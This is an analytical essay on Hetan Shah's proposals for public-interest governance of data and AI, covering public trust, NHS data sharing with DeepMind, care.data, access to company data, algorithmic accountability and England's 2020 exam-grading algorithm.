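# Hetan Shah on governing data and AI in the public interest

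## Hetan Shah's career and the test of trustworthiness

Hetan Shah has been chief executive of the British Academy, the national body that represents and funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, since February 2020. He writes and speaks about who should control data, what public bodies should ask of the companies that want it, and how governments should bring algorithms and artificial intelligence into services such as health care. His proposals mostly concern institutional arrangements such as contracts, regulators, rights of appeal and ways of consulting people. Nearly all of them rest on the claim that a lawful and useful technology can still fail because the public will not accept it.

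### From charities to the British Academy

Shah came to data from public policy. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, graduating in 1996, and later earned a law diploma, a master's degree in history and politics and a certificate in economics. He called himself "a professional charity chief exec" on *Episode #115* of The PolicyViz Podcast, in about 2018, and said he had earlier done policy work in think tanks. He was running the national charity Think Global when the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the professional body for British statisticians, hired him as executive director in October 2011.

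The society's founding purpose helps explain why Shah fitted there. In Statistics Views' *I was attracted to an organisation that cares about data and evidence*, an interview from about 2015, he pointed to its founding statements, which were about using data to help solve social problems. He spent much of the next eight years on that purpose. The society gathered its positions in a ten-point Data Manifesto so that it could answer politicians quickly. Shah made the case for it in *Both the Government and the private sector must harness the transformative potential of data*, arguing that better use of data would improve policy and business, and that the country should make statistical literacy a priority. The Statistical Ambassadors scheme trained statisticians in public engagement and paired them with charities and the media, while Statisticians for Society sent volunteers to charities that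 needed analysis.

Shah kept the RSS out of fact-checking because Full Fact and Channel 4 already checked politicians' numbers every day. Instead, the RSS gave a prize for good statistical journalism, which drew about a hundred entries in one year. Shah told Statistics Views that he preferred building pride in good work to reprimanding people. He also wanted the people who understood the figures to have more standing inside government. *Statisticians should be given seats on boards, says Shah* (Brecknell, 2013) reported his complaint to Civil Service World that departments' senior statisticians had sat at or near board level in the 1970s and no longer did.

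By 2019 Shah had taken on roles beyond the RSS. Malloy, in *An Ethical Path*, an interview for The Actuary, introduced him as a man of many hats, among them deputy chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI that he had helped to found. Shah left the RSS that year. He is now chief executive of the British Academy and chairs Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run figures on global problems. In 2024 Parliament appointed him to the board of the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending. In July 2026 the London School of Economics announced, in *Hetan Shah, Chief Executive of the British Academy, joins DSI* (2026), that he would be a visiting professor in practice at its Data Science Institute. None of these posts is with a company that builds AI, which may be part of why Shah tends to start from the position of the hospital or the citizen.

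### The argument, step by step

Shah made an early version of this argument in November 2017 to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, during its inquiry into algorithms in decision-making. He said in *Oral evidence* (2017) that innovation of any sort needs "a public licence to operate", and that algorithms could lose theirs as genetically modified (GM) food had. The licence is a metaphor for the public acceptance that a technology needs, beyond legal permission, before people will use it widely. The claim is hard to test because nobody issues this licence or can say exactly when it lapses.

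The Royal Statistical Society's *The use of algorithms in decision making* (2017), written evidence to the same inquiry while Shah ran the society, argued that even uses of data that people on balance approve of, such as medical research, can suffer badly when trust is lost. Good intentions and good results do not protect them from this.

In *Algorithmic accountability* (2018), a paper for a Royal Society journal, Shah wrote that the licence has to rest on trustworthiness, meaning that an organisation deserves trust because of how it behaves and how others govern it. An advertising campaign might make people more trusting, but it would not improve the organisation's conduct, which is what Shah wants to change.

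Shah's lists of what makes a use of data trustworthy vary with the audience. The 2018 paper lists greater transparency, monitoring of outcomes and improved governance. Shah (2025), in *How do we make a success of Artificial Intelligence in health?*, asks for independent-minded evaluation to screen out "snake oil", clear lines of accountability, and a stronger public voice in how the health service uses technology. Governance and public dialogue recur throughout. Public dialogue here means structured discussion in which members of the public learn about an issue and help to shape decisions on it.

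On The PolicyViz Podcast, Shah said that people who worry about data ethics jump too quickly to privacy and bias, whereas the public starts with what the data is for. He gave the examples of a health study and a casino that estimates how much each visitor will spend in order to push them to spend more. Even if both handled personal data securely, most people would be much happier to contribute to the health study. In less obvious cases, an organisation needs dialogue with the public to learn which uses people accept.

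### What O'Neill adds

Shah credits the distinction between trust and trustworthiness to Onora O'Neill, a philosopher, member of the House of Lords and former president of the British Academy. O'Neill discussed the subject in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, excerpted that year as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. Her most concise statement of the distinction is her June 2013 talk at TEDxHousesOfParliament, *What we don't understand about trust*.

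O'Neill thinks we should aim to place trust well and refuse it well, by judging whether a person is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She would trust a certain primary school teacher to teach children to read, but not to drive the school minibus. She considers the common claims that trust has declined, that there should be more of it and that somebody ought to rebuild it all muddled. More trust is a poor aim because some people do not deserve any. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much.

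Rebuilding trust is also a poor aim, because trust is something other people give. An institution can only be trustworthy and provide usable evidence that it is. O'Neill gives the example of the shop where she buys socks, which accepts returns without asking questions. This makes the shop vulnerable to her, which is good evidence that it means what it says.

This fills a gap in Shah's reasoning. A licence to operate depends on what people accept, and people can refuse a trustworthy system or accept an untrustworthy one, as Madoff's clients did. Trustworthiness produces acceptance only if outsiders can see it, so a hospital that tests its diagnostic software carefully also needs to publish the results. On O'Neill's account, it should also accept some consequences if the software fails, for example by offering patients an appeal or redress.

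O'Neill's warning about accountability systems also applies to Shah's own remedies. Institutions have spent decades building these systems to help the public judge them, but she thinks many of them make that harder. A midwife told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. "Better governance" for algorithms could easily have the same problem, producing assessments that distract staff and that no patient could use to judge anything. Whether a given proposal of Shah's avoids this depends on its details.

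### Genetically modified food and stem cells

Shah's main historical evidence is a comparison between GM food and stem cell research. GM food met a public backlash in Britain and elsewhere in Europe in the 1990s, while research on stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of cell and so might repair damaged tissue, went ahead quickly. Khan (2020), in *Research summary*, a digest of the 2018 paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that Shah attributes the difference to the careful public dialogue that accompanied stem cell work as it developed.

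There is some truth in this. Some stem cells come from human embryos, so they seemed the more controversial of the two technologies. Anyone who assumed that the public simply rejects whatever sounds unnatural would have wrongly predicted more opposition to stem cells.

But the cases differ in more than dialogue, and money and political backing are one rival explanation. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Bioengineering* that stem cells had "clearly benefited from strong Government leadership" and generous public and private funding, while GM crops had received less of both. The causation could run either way, since ministers find it easier to lead when voters are not protesting, but leadership and funding could explain why stem cells moved faster even if dialogue had no effect.

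Who benefits also matters. European shoppers rebelled against modified foods "in which they saw little benefit", according to *Gene editing advocates ignore history at their peril*, an article by a former reviewer of public dialogue on GM crops that the campaign site GMWatch reposted. Stem cell research, by contrast, offered hope of treatment for sick people. People who see no benefit to themselves in a product have little reason to accept even a small risk, however well the manufacturer has consulted.

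Food was also a difficult area in which to introduce anything new. The Food Ethics Council places the GM dispute among a series of controversies that included bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease", over which the public had reason to doubt official reassurance. The worry has lasted, and the Royal Society noted in its *Genetic Technologies Public Dialogue* that the general public was more concerned than scientists about health risks, especially from plants grown for food.

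The later history of GM poses another problem for Shah, because Britain kept debating it after the 1990s without settling the matter. The article on GMWatch describes decades of organised conversation, some polite and some angry, and its author suspects that a government scientist who called for a fresh debate mainly wanted a different answer from last time. Shah can reply that this dialogue came too late, after positions had hardened, and he may be right. The case for early dialogue then depends heavily on stem cells, a single success that had several other factors in its favour.

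The Food Ethics Council's diagnosis seems better. It argues that giving people more access to decisions about science will not earn their trust by itself, and that they also need to be able to challenge the values and assumptions that researchers and regulators build in. If a dialogue starts after the purpose is fixed, participants can only discuss how the work is presented. They must also be able to say no, which O'Neill called "intelligently refused trust". An organiser who treats every refusal as a failure of communication is again asking for more trust.

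Public refusal can stop a technology that scientists and officials favour, which is reason enough to find out early what people object to. But two cases are too few to show how much acceptance a given amount of dialogue will produce.

### Fear of AI, and the people who use it anyway

Shah cites survey evidence that AI's licence is now in doubt. His essay for the funding body UK Research and Innovation, *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* (2026), opens with three figures from King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Of the UK public, 41% say they are afraid of AI, only 24% think it is positive for humanity, and 39% disagree that it is.

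From 16 to 29 April 2026, the polling company Opinium surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 UK adults aged 16 and over for the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and its Policy Institute, where Shah is a visiting professor. Asked whether they agreed or disagreed with general statements about AI, between a quarter and a third of people took neither side. Women were much less likely than men to agree that AI is positive for humanity (18% against 30%).

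O'Neill would consider this a poor measure of trust. She calls opinion polls "very bad guides" because they measure a generic attitude, whereas sensible people make distinctions. If you were asked whether you trust fishmongers, you would want to know what you were trusting them to do. Similarly, a respondent who said they were afraid of AI might have been thinking of a lost job, a faked video or a machine reading their X-ray, and these call for different remedies. Shah relies on this kind of polling a few paragraphs before borrowing O'Neill's distinction.

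The survey also found, though the essay leaves this out, that 43% of the public expected to use AI in the future and 26% did not. The gap between mood and behaviour is even clearer worldwide. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, in September 2026, that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Shah warned MPs in 2017 that AI might lose its licence, but nine years later people are using it on an enormous scale, even though many of them dislike it.

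This could mean that AI already has its social licence and got it without much dialogue. Informed Futures' *Discussion of Social Licence* argues that communities decide the fate of a disruptive technology either by deliberating, as with new medicines, or through the market. Margarine won acceptance through the market, despite objections from a dairy lobby that trusted "cows more than chemists". Chatbots seem to have won acceptance in much the same way.

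The best reply on Shah's behalf is that choosing to use a chatbot is different from accepting a decision that somebody else's system makes about you. A person who dislikes a chatbot's answer can close the window. At the 2017 hearing, Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute listed other uses: deciding who gets hired, who gets a loan and perhaps how long someone stays in prison. Louise Amoore, a geographer at Durham University, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the scores such systems produce can make it harder for staff to go against the algorithm, and gave cancer doctors and border guards as examples. The patient and the traveller did not choose the software and cannot opt out of it, so usage figures don't show whether they accept it.

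The survey results are at least consistent with this. Two-thirds of people wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, so many who expect to use AI must also want it restrained. The study's leaders read the public mood differently. Elena Simperl, who directs the AI institute, said the public wanted people to do AI better, not to slow it down, while Bobby Duffy, who directs the Policy Institute, saw an instinct to move more carefully.

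The reply works, but it limits Shah's argument about a licence to operate to the uses of AI that people cannot easily refuse. It also weakens the comparison with GM food, because shoppers could refuse modified food, and did. In that respect GM food is more like a chatbot than a hospital risk score, although fear has so far done little to hold back chatbot use. The failed care.data project to link patients' records, which Shah also cites, is a closer precedent because it used data from people who had not chosen a product as shoppers do.

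## Sharing data between public bodies and companies

When a hospital shares patients' records with a technology company, it makes a decision for people who may never hear about it. In *The DeepMind debacle demands dialogue on data*, a 2017 column in *Nature*, Shah drew three lessons from one such case, in which the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals, shared records with DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence subsidiary. He argued that a public body should disclose what data it transfers, transfer no more than the task needs, and strengthen its governance before sharing any.

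### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, report that Royal Free clinicians approached DeepMind in July 2015, although the company had no experience of providing healthcare. The result was Streams, a phone app that alerts staff when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. DeepMind began receiving patient records that November. It announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning how much data it had received, and the public learned the scale only in April, after a New Scientist investigation.

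Shah thinks open contracting (publishing public contracts and the process behind them) would have raised awkward questions early, such as why a Google company should build what he called "a relatively simple app". By DeepMind's account, Streams used no machine learning and ran a formula that the NHS had already published. Broad and Sasse (2016), in *Google deep in trust issues around use of UK patient data*, thought DeepMind could almost certainly store the records safely, but they still saw a problem because "people don't like surprises".

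The amount of data is harder to defend. DeepMind received identifiable records on 1.6 million patients, going back more than five years. The records covered every admission and blood test, as well as treatment unrelated to kidneys, such as setting broken bones. UK rules let a hospital assume a patient's consent when it shares a record with someone directly caring for that patient. The Royal Free said that kidney injury affected more than one in six in-patients. Powles and Hodson inferred from this that DeepMind might have had no direct care relationship with as many as five-sixths of the patients, though they called the figure very unclear.

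An alert system has to cover patients before anyone knows who will fall ill, and a doctor needs earlier results to interpret a new one, so the hospital had some reason to share its current patients' histories. That doesn't explain why DeepMind needed records of people who had never had a blood test, or who had left the hospital or died.

Shah wants agreements to specify clear limits, and DeepMind's shows why a public promise is not enough. DeepMind told the public that the data was for kidney care. The eight-page contract also allowed tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems", placed no restriction on AI, and did not specify how Google would keep the records separate from its other data. Powles and Hodson saw no reason to doubt DeepMind's sincerity when it promised never to link the records to Google accounts. But even a sincere promise offers little protection if the company later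 changes its plans or management.

The trust had not assessed the effect on privacy before it handed over the records, which Shah found shocking. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that it was not satisfied the trust had a legal basis for using the data to test the app. The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to comply in future, but did not fine it or make it take the data back. Shah called this a "rap on the knuckles" that was unlikely to deter worse misuse. He is probably right about deterrence, but a fine would have come out of the budget for treating the same patients. An order to delete whatever data the app did not need would have been a better penalty, because it would have removed the benefit of collecting too much.

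DeepMind responded to the ruling in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, where it conceded that it had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians and neglected its accountability to patients and the public. It had since replaced the 2015 agreement with a much fuller one, published its later NHS contracts and invited nine independent reviewers to scrutinise its health work. Shah credited DeepMind for the panel, which had its own budget and whose members did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements. The company also reported that nurses said the app saved them up to two hours a day.

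DeepMind held to its position on its legal role, stressing that the ICO had treated it as a "data processor", which handles data on somebody else's instructions, and the hospital as the controller, which decides what the data is for. *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018) recounts that in May 2017 the company had complained formally to the journal that published Powles and Hodson. Its published letter and appendix listed 47 points of disagreement. Powles and Hodson replied that they had never accused DeepMind of misusing data. They objected that the company had no valid legal basis for holding every patient's record, and that the contract gave too little protection if anybody did misuse the records. They also thought that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, and that the ICO had accepted the "processor" label without giving evidence for it.

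The ICO's ruling supports the critics on the legal basis, at least for the testing phase. The argument about labels matters too, because the controller carries most of the legal responsibility but may be unable to scrutinise a supplier that understands the technology far better. The legal scholar Nora Ni Loideain makes this point in the Royal Society's *Data management*, a collection of short papers. A hospital that wants to follow Shah's advice on governance therefore needs some technical expertise of its own.

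Google moved Streams from DeepMind into its own health division in 2019, which also ended the independent panel, and withdrew the app in 2021. A claim for damages on behalf of about 1.6 million patients failed in the High Court in 2023 and in the Court of Appeal in 2024. The end of the panel shows a weakness in the arrangement Shah had praised, because a company can close an oversight body it set up for itself. A hospital would do better to write the oversight into the contract, with terms that still apply if the product changes hands.

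### The failure of care.data

Publicity alone would not have been enough either. In 2013 NHS England launched care.data, a scheme to link general practitioner (GP) records with hospital data across England. It collapsed despite having a legal mandate and a public information campaign.

Shah uses the care.data episode to show how far the damage from lost trust can spread. In October 2016 he gave evidence to MPs on a bill that would help researchers use government data. Hansard's *Digital Economy Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2016) records that he found it "slightly odd" that the bill left out health data, since researchers particularly wanted to connect survey answers with health outcomes. He understood that the omission came from concern left over from care.data, a mishandled scheme that had made ministers wary of helping even researchers who had nothing to do with it.

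The history of care.data supports Shah's view. According to the Institute for Government (2023), an independent think tank, the scheme stopped in 2014 and ended permanently in 2016. When the NHS planned to start a successor in September 2021, several groups cited care.data in objecting to it, and campaigners again complained about a lack of transparency and possible use of the data by private companies. The government postponed the launch.

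Scholarly accounts suggest people had good reasons to object. *Big health data*, an analysis in a medical ethics journal, found that the information campaign did not make clear how patients could opt out or how the scheme would share personal information with commercial organisations. *Care.data and access to UK health records*, by Presser, Hruskova and colleagues, also identifies weak protection of anonymity and conflict with doctors as problems. It recommends simpler consent rules and strong oversight of anyone who buys patient data.

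These are faults in the scheme as well as in its presentation. A better conversation about the same plan might only have led people to reject it sooner. Dialogue could have saved care.data only if the NHS had been willing to change who could buy the data and how patients could opt out.

### Why public bodies should drive a harder bargain

Shah thinks the Royal Free also misjudged its own strength. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in November 2017 that the "magic of the algorithm company" had seduced the hospital, even though the hospital had the really important thing, the dataset. There is some evidence for this in a memorandum that Powles and Hodson examined, which lists "reputational gain from a strategic alliance with an unrivalled partner" as one reason for the partnership. They think DeepMind mostly wanted data for machine learning research.

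Shah argues that more and more companies can supply algorithms, but only the state holds the nation's health, tax and benefit records, which suppliers need for any work in public policy. In an ordinary market, a party with such a monopoly would set the terms. Two other witnesses supported him. Nick Jennings, a professor of artificial intelligence at Imperial College London, said the algorithms were "not the clever part". Adrian Weller said large companies could release their code because their power came from their data.

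The hospital loses this advantage if it signs an exclusive contract, because it cannot then bring in a rival when the contract comes up for renewal or ask another team to check the first one's results. The law already partly matches Shah's position. The National Archives explains that regulations from 2015 prohibit exclusive agreements for the re-use of public sector information, except to digitise cultural resources or where a public service has no other way to operate. But even without an exclusive contract, competitors may never get a real chance if staff come to depend on one supplier's app, or if only that supplier has cleaned the records.

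Shah does not discuss a weakness in the NHS's bargaining position. The NHS as a whole has a near-monopoly on British patients' records, but individual trusts sign the contracts. A company that dislikes one hospital's terms can try another, and DeepMind did sign agreements with several trusts. Hospitals can only use their collective strength if they ask for roughly the same terms.

The Royal Statistical Society's *New recommendations for utilising public sector data* reports that the committee's MPs recommended in 2018 that the Crown Commercial Service, the government's purchasing agency, set out a model for how public bodies and companies should develop algorithms together. Norman Lamb, the committee's chair, warned that public bodies were already making deals without such a model. Shah welcomed the committee's report, saying that the public sector could otherwise be "taken for a ride". He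 wanted suppliers to allow their algorithms' outcomes to be reviewed for discrimination, and had told MPs that it was useful to see the data a company used to train its system.

Money is a more difficult term to settle. The Nuffield Foundation's *The Value of Data* (2020) warned that some public datasets may be difficult or impossible to price, though companies were already gaining access to them. Tennison's *What is a fair exchange for access to public data?* adds that charging shuts out start-ups with little cash, makes the government look willing to sell people's data, and might tempt it to relax privacy controls for the income. But giving the data away is also unpopular. Research described by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) found public concern that companies, especially foreign ones, would profit unfairly from it. Since charging eases the worry about exploitation but worsens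 the worry about privacy, there is good reason to concentrate on conditions of use, as Shah mostly does.

At the 2017 hearing, Louise Amoore said she did not want MPs to think of the data as entirely separate from the algorithm, because developers keep refining a system as it processes new data. If so, the hospital has the most bargaining power before it shares any records. Afterwards the supplier may have a better product that it can sell elsewhere, and the hospital cannot undo the improvement by taking the records back. A contract should therefore settle who benefits from what the supplier learns, as well as who keeps the data.

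### Opening company data to public use

Shah also wants data to flow from companies to the public. He makes this case in his 2018 comment for Nature, *Use our personal data for the common good*. Official statistics are the most developed example.

At the 2016 hearing on the Digital Economy Bill, Shah described how the government measured inflation. Every month it sent people with clipboards to record the prices of 100,000 items in 140 places, though shops' scanners already held the prices customers had paid. *Letter from Sir Andrew Dilnot to Chris Skidmore MP* (Dilnot, 2016), written for the UK Statistics Authority, called the bill "a unique opportunity" to transform the country's statistics. Parliament passed the bill in 2017, and the resulting Digital Economy Act lets official statisticians require data from public bodies and larger businesses.

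The Act is weaker for outside researchers who want government data. Shah described it to MPs as a "permissive power". A department may share data with an accredited researcher working in the public interest and in a secure setting, but it can refuse. He hoped that clearer law would reassure departments that were nervous about sharing data. That November, however, the Royal Statistical Society complained in its *RSS response to Digital Economy Act 2017 Consultation* (2017) that it was still unclear which legal routes existed and what rules applied to them.

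Some of the reluctance remained six years later. Shah told MPs, in the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Transforming the UK's Evidence Base* (2023), that access had improved but researchers needed more places from which to use secure data. Gemma Tetlow, chief economist at the Institute for Government, had heard of cases where two departments were each willing to link their data as long as the other sent its data over. A power that only permits sharing does little about this, and a duty to share, or at least to give reasons for refusing, might do more.

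Some of the data that Shah asked for in 2023 raises few privacy problems, such as Royal Mail's postcode address file and the energy data that the International Energy Agency charges for even though governments fund it. Bank records are more sensitive. Tett describes in *Privacy concerns collide with the public interest in data* how Statistics Canada asked banks for the individual transactions of 500,000 customers to track the economy. Canadian law required companies to help the agency, but it also made bank records confidential. In 2016 the economist Charles Bean, sitting beside Shah, had called Canada a model because researchers there used anonymised data in a controlled laboratory and he knew of no leaks. But keeping data safe does not settle whether an agency should have it, as DeepMind had also found.

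Shah suggested that society treat the personal data held by companies such as Facebook as intellectual property and release it after a limited time, just as drug patents expire (*Data held by industry should be used for public good, says Shah*, Research Professional News, 2018). Otherwise, he said, technology companies might still have exclusive access to the data 15 or 20 years after collecting it.

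This would create a data commons, meaning data that society holds as a shared public resource, with rules on who may use it and for what. Shah listed "data as commons" among possible ways to regulate data monopolies in his 2017 contribution to the Royal Society collection, but did not develop the idea. The rules are essential, so a database that anybody could download would not qualify. The Ada Lovelace Institute draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who argued that a commons depends on careful collective management by the people it concerns.

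The Open Data Institute, which works on how societies should share data, disagreed with calls for individuals to own the data about themselves. Many people made this argument after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook users' data reportedly reached a political consultancy. But hardly any data concerns just one person. DNA also reveals things about parents and children, and a bank account shows whom its holder pays. Society has a claim to data too, as it does with the census. And most people lack the time and skill to check what a company does with their data. The institute wants the law to set out rights and responsibilities for individuals, governments and the organisations that hold data.

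This argument supports Shah's aim but counts against the comparison with patents. If personal data is intellectual property, the company owns it until the term runs out. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* warns that new property rights would strengthen existing monopolies, and proposes rights of access instead. Facebook's position also lacks the bargain behind a patent, in which an inventor gets a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. Facebook's users supplied much of the data, and the company keeps it to itself.

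Privacy is a bigger problem for the comparison with patents. An expired drug patent reveals nothing about anyone's private life, but a 20-year-old record of an illness could still embarrass the patient. Release would therefore have to mean supervised access, in secure settings like those researchers already use for government data. A fixed release date could also lead companies to keep data they would otherwise have deleted, which would put more data at risk of theft, or to delete data shortly before the deadline, leaving researchers without it.

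The objection that sharing would discourage companies from collecting data seems weaker, because fifteen years is a long time to profit from records of what people clicked on. The IMF's *Why Data Should Be Shared* (2025) argues that innovation increases when several companies can apply their ideas to the same data. Its best example is a 1950s antitrust settlement that made AT&T license its transistor patents to American companies for free, which helped to start Silicon Valley. The example addresses the worry about incentives but not the one about privacy, since transistor patents don't contain personal data such as medical histories.

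A less drastic option is for the company to act as a data steward, looking after data for others' benefit rather than as its own property. Approved researchers could query the data where it is held, which avoids making another copy. But this depends on the company's cooperation, and *Big data for good* (2018) reports that companies with a lot of data have historically resisted sharing it for the public good. *Opening industry data* points to the reputation and customer loyalty they can gain from openness. Those benefits give a company a reason to share data that makes it look good, but much less reason to share data on, say, how its product affects teenagers. Researchers will probably need a legal right of access to that kind of data.

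UK policy in 2026 only partly matches what Shah proposed. The Digital Economy Act still governs much of researchers' access to government data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to require companies to share customer data at the customer's request and to give researchers access to information about online safety. Neither law makes companies release personal data after a fixed term, as Shah proposed. In *From student loans to AI in the NHS*, the Royal Statistical Society, his former employer, still asks Parliament for better linkage of health data and a coordinated approach to public trust, ten years after he asked MPs to make room for health data in the bill.

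## Making algorithms accountable and choosing who oversees them

A hospital that negotiates well can still buy software that treats some of its patients badly. Those patients had no part in the contract, so they need another way to find out what happened and have it put right. Algorithmic accountability, the subject and title of Shah's 2018 paper, means arrangements that make those who use an algorithm explain its results, answer for them and remedy any harm.

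### From checking the data to offering redress

*Algorithmic accountability* proposes several measures, most of which Shah had put to MPs the previous November. An organisation would probably carry them out in roughly this order: check the data and pilot the system, publish whatever is useful, monitor outcomes for different groups, let people challenge decisions and get redress, and train staff under a code of conduct. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a later review, cites Shah for the view that no single mechanism is enough.

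The data comes first because an algorithm that learns from past decisions tends to repeat them. Shah told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that a company that asks for more people like its current best staff should not be too surprised to get "lots of old white men". Software can also counter prejudice. Shah's example was Applied, a recruitment tool from the Behavioural Insights Team (the "nudge unit") that hides candidates' names from recruiters.

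An algorithm can still disadvantage a group after prejudice is removed from the records, as Adrian Weller explained at the same hearing. Suppose a bank lends only when it is 98% sure of repayment. An applicant from a group with few past borrowers may be very likely to repay, but the bank has too little data to be that sure. A pilot might catch this if it included enough people from the group. Khan's summary of *Algorithmic accountability* lists piloting on several datasets among Shah's recommendations.

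Monitoring outcomes is probably the most important part of Shah's scheme. A regulator specifies what it will measure, such as the rate at which men and women get interviews, and checks the results without looking inside the algorithm. For this to work, the organisation must record people's sex or ethnicity, even if it hides those facts from the algorithm. Hiding them does not guarantee equal treatment. Louise Amoore told MPs that American sentencing algorithms had used postcodes and past patterns of crime as substitutes for race.

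Somebody also has to choose how to measure fairness. Weller pointed out that engineers like to define it as equality of one particular thing, which may not be what everybody else means by it. The Royal Statistical Society, in its April 2017 evidence to the same inquiry, suggested also comparing an algorithm's decisions with those people would have made without it. This comparison seems essential, because a biased algorithm may still be an improvement on a more biased manager, even if it rejects some people unfairly.

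The society also wanted people to be able to appeal when an important decision had discriminated against them. It is hard for people to appeal a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford Internet Institute, told MPs that the EU's new data protection law mentioned a right to an explanation only in a non-binding passage. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since let organisations make more kinds of significant decisions entirely by machine, provided they tell people and let them contest the result.

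Shah's remaining measures concern the people who build the systems. He asked MPs to tell universities to include ethics in data science courses, and argued that the profession was still small enough to influence from the start. Amoore was doubtful, because anyone could already download an algorithm and its designer would never know where it had gone. Her objection is stronger now that a manager with no statistical training, whom a professional code does not cover, can ask a chatbot to write a scoring tool. Outcome monitoring still applies to that manager.

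### How far transparency helps

Shah expects less from publishing algorithms than many campaigners do. In 2017, New York City was considering a bill to make its agencies publish their algorithms' source code, and Shah thought it might be of some use. Amoore thought full transparency was impossible and probably undesirable. She asked what a court would do with the 60 million parameters (the numbers a system adjusts as it learns) in AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition system.

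Shah largely accepted this point about code but thought it more useful to disclose the training data and what would have needed to be different for the decision to change. Wachter and two colleagues call the second a counterfactual explanation. In Wachter's example, a bank tells an applicant that it rejected them because their income was £30,000 and would have accepted them at £45,000. The applicant can then correct a wrong figure or reapply after a pay rise, and the bank doesn't have to explain the whole model.

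An explanation can mislead, though. Weller described a bookseller that used to tell customers that it recommended a book because of an earlier purchase. He thought this explanation was designed to make them click and didn't accurately describe how the system worked. Lenders and employers have similar reasons to give the explanation that causes them the least trouble, so someone independent needs to be able to check it against the system.

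The computer scientist Joshua Kroll, writing in the same journal issue as Shah, was more optimistic about understanding the systems. Kroll argued that people can always understand software at some level, through its design, purpose, inputs and outputs, even if nobody can follow every calculation. One of Amoore's examples supports this. A system for assessing pneumonia patients linked asthma to good outcomes because hospitals had been treating patients with asthma urgently. Publishing the parameters would not have helped much, but a doctor who knew how the hospital worked could have spotted the mistake.

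Kroll argues that an organisation cannot excuse itself by saying that its algorithm is a black box. Shah's approach is less strict because it relies on outcomes, which allows a regulator to proceed without a full explanation. The Royal Statistical Society was closer to Kroll on one point, saying in its evidence that credit-scoring companies appeared able to explain their algorithms to regulators. It recommended a review to see what other industries could learn. Seven months later, Shah told MPs that he was sceptical of such claims.

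Kroll did not want everything made public. The society's evidence quotes his warning that publishing how officials select travellers for extra security checks would defeat the purpose. A regulator could inspect such a system in private, but travellers would then have to trust the regulator's findings. *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society*, the introduction to the journal issue, rightly notes that accountability is hard to enforce without transparency.

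Even if an organisation explains a decision honestly, Shah's measures do not settle whether anyone should accept the explanation. Reuben Binns takes up that question in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. He draws on public reason, the principle in political philosophy that people who hold power over others should justify it on grounds those others could reasonably accept, even if they have different values. A lender might accurately explain a refusal by proving that people with the applicant's surname repay less often, but the applicant would still have good reason to reject that justification.

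### England's exam grades in 2020

England's school exams in 2020, two years after Shah's paper, illustrate both the measures and their limits. The pandemic forced the government to cancel them, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. An algorithm then worked out a spread of grades for each school, largely from its results in earlier years, and assigned those grades to pupils in order of rank.

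Pupils got their A-level results on 13 August, and about 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Four days later, after protests, the government abandoned the algorithm and gave pupils the teacher's estimate wherever it was higher. Khan's summary, published that month, mentions a government scrapping an exam algorithm's results as an example of the public's power.

Ofqual made some effort to be accountable. It tested the method on the previous year's results, but teachers had not ranked pupils that year, so it used the order of their actual exam marks instead. The test therefore could not show how well the method would work with rankings that teachers had guessed. Ofqual also faced a version of Weller's problem of thin data. Very small classes had too few pupils for the statistical method, so those pupils kept their teachers' estimated grades, which tended to be generous.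 Small classes are more common in private schools.

Ofqual published a long technical report, but only on results day, when it was too late for outsiders to improve the method. The Royal Statistical Society, which Shah had left the year before, had offered two experts to advise on the method. They did not take part because the society objected to the confidentiality terms Ofqual wanted.

The monitoring is a bigger problem for Shah's argument, because Ofqual compared the results of different groups and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. An algorithm can be fair to groups on average and still be unfair to a brilliant pupil at a school that has never had a top grade, and the kind of monitoring Shah recommends would miss that pupil. An appeal might have helped, but appeals had to go through the school and could not challenge the teacher's ranking.

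The algorithm was not especially hard to understand either. Many disappointed pupils could have been given a clear and accurate counterfactual explanation, which is that they would have got an A if earlier pupils at their school had done better. That was why they were angry. The explanation fails Binns's test because a pupil can reasonably refuse to be marked down for exams that other people sat.

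Ofqual overrode teachers' estimates because they were too high overall, and the share of top grades jumped after the reversal. It had to choose between keeping grades comparable from year to year and judging each pupil on their own work. Pupils should have had a chance to argue about that choice before August, since publishing better information on results day would have been too late.

### A new body or a stronger regulator

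Ofqual was also the regulator for its sector, and Shah wanted sector regulators to oversee algorithms. He advised the committee's chair to ask all the major regulators in writing what they were doing about algorithms. Nick Jennings agreed, saying that a separate algorithm regulator would constantly conflict with the regulators for energy, health and other sectors. Amoore replied that algorithms move between sectors, and gave the example of one designed to detect casino fraud that was later used to predict crime. The exam case adds another difficulty, because when a regulator runs the algorithm itself, somebody outside the sector has to check it.

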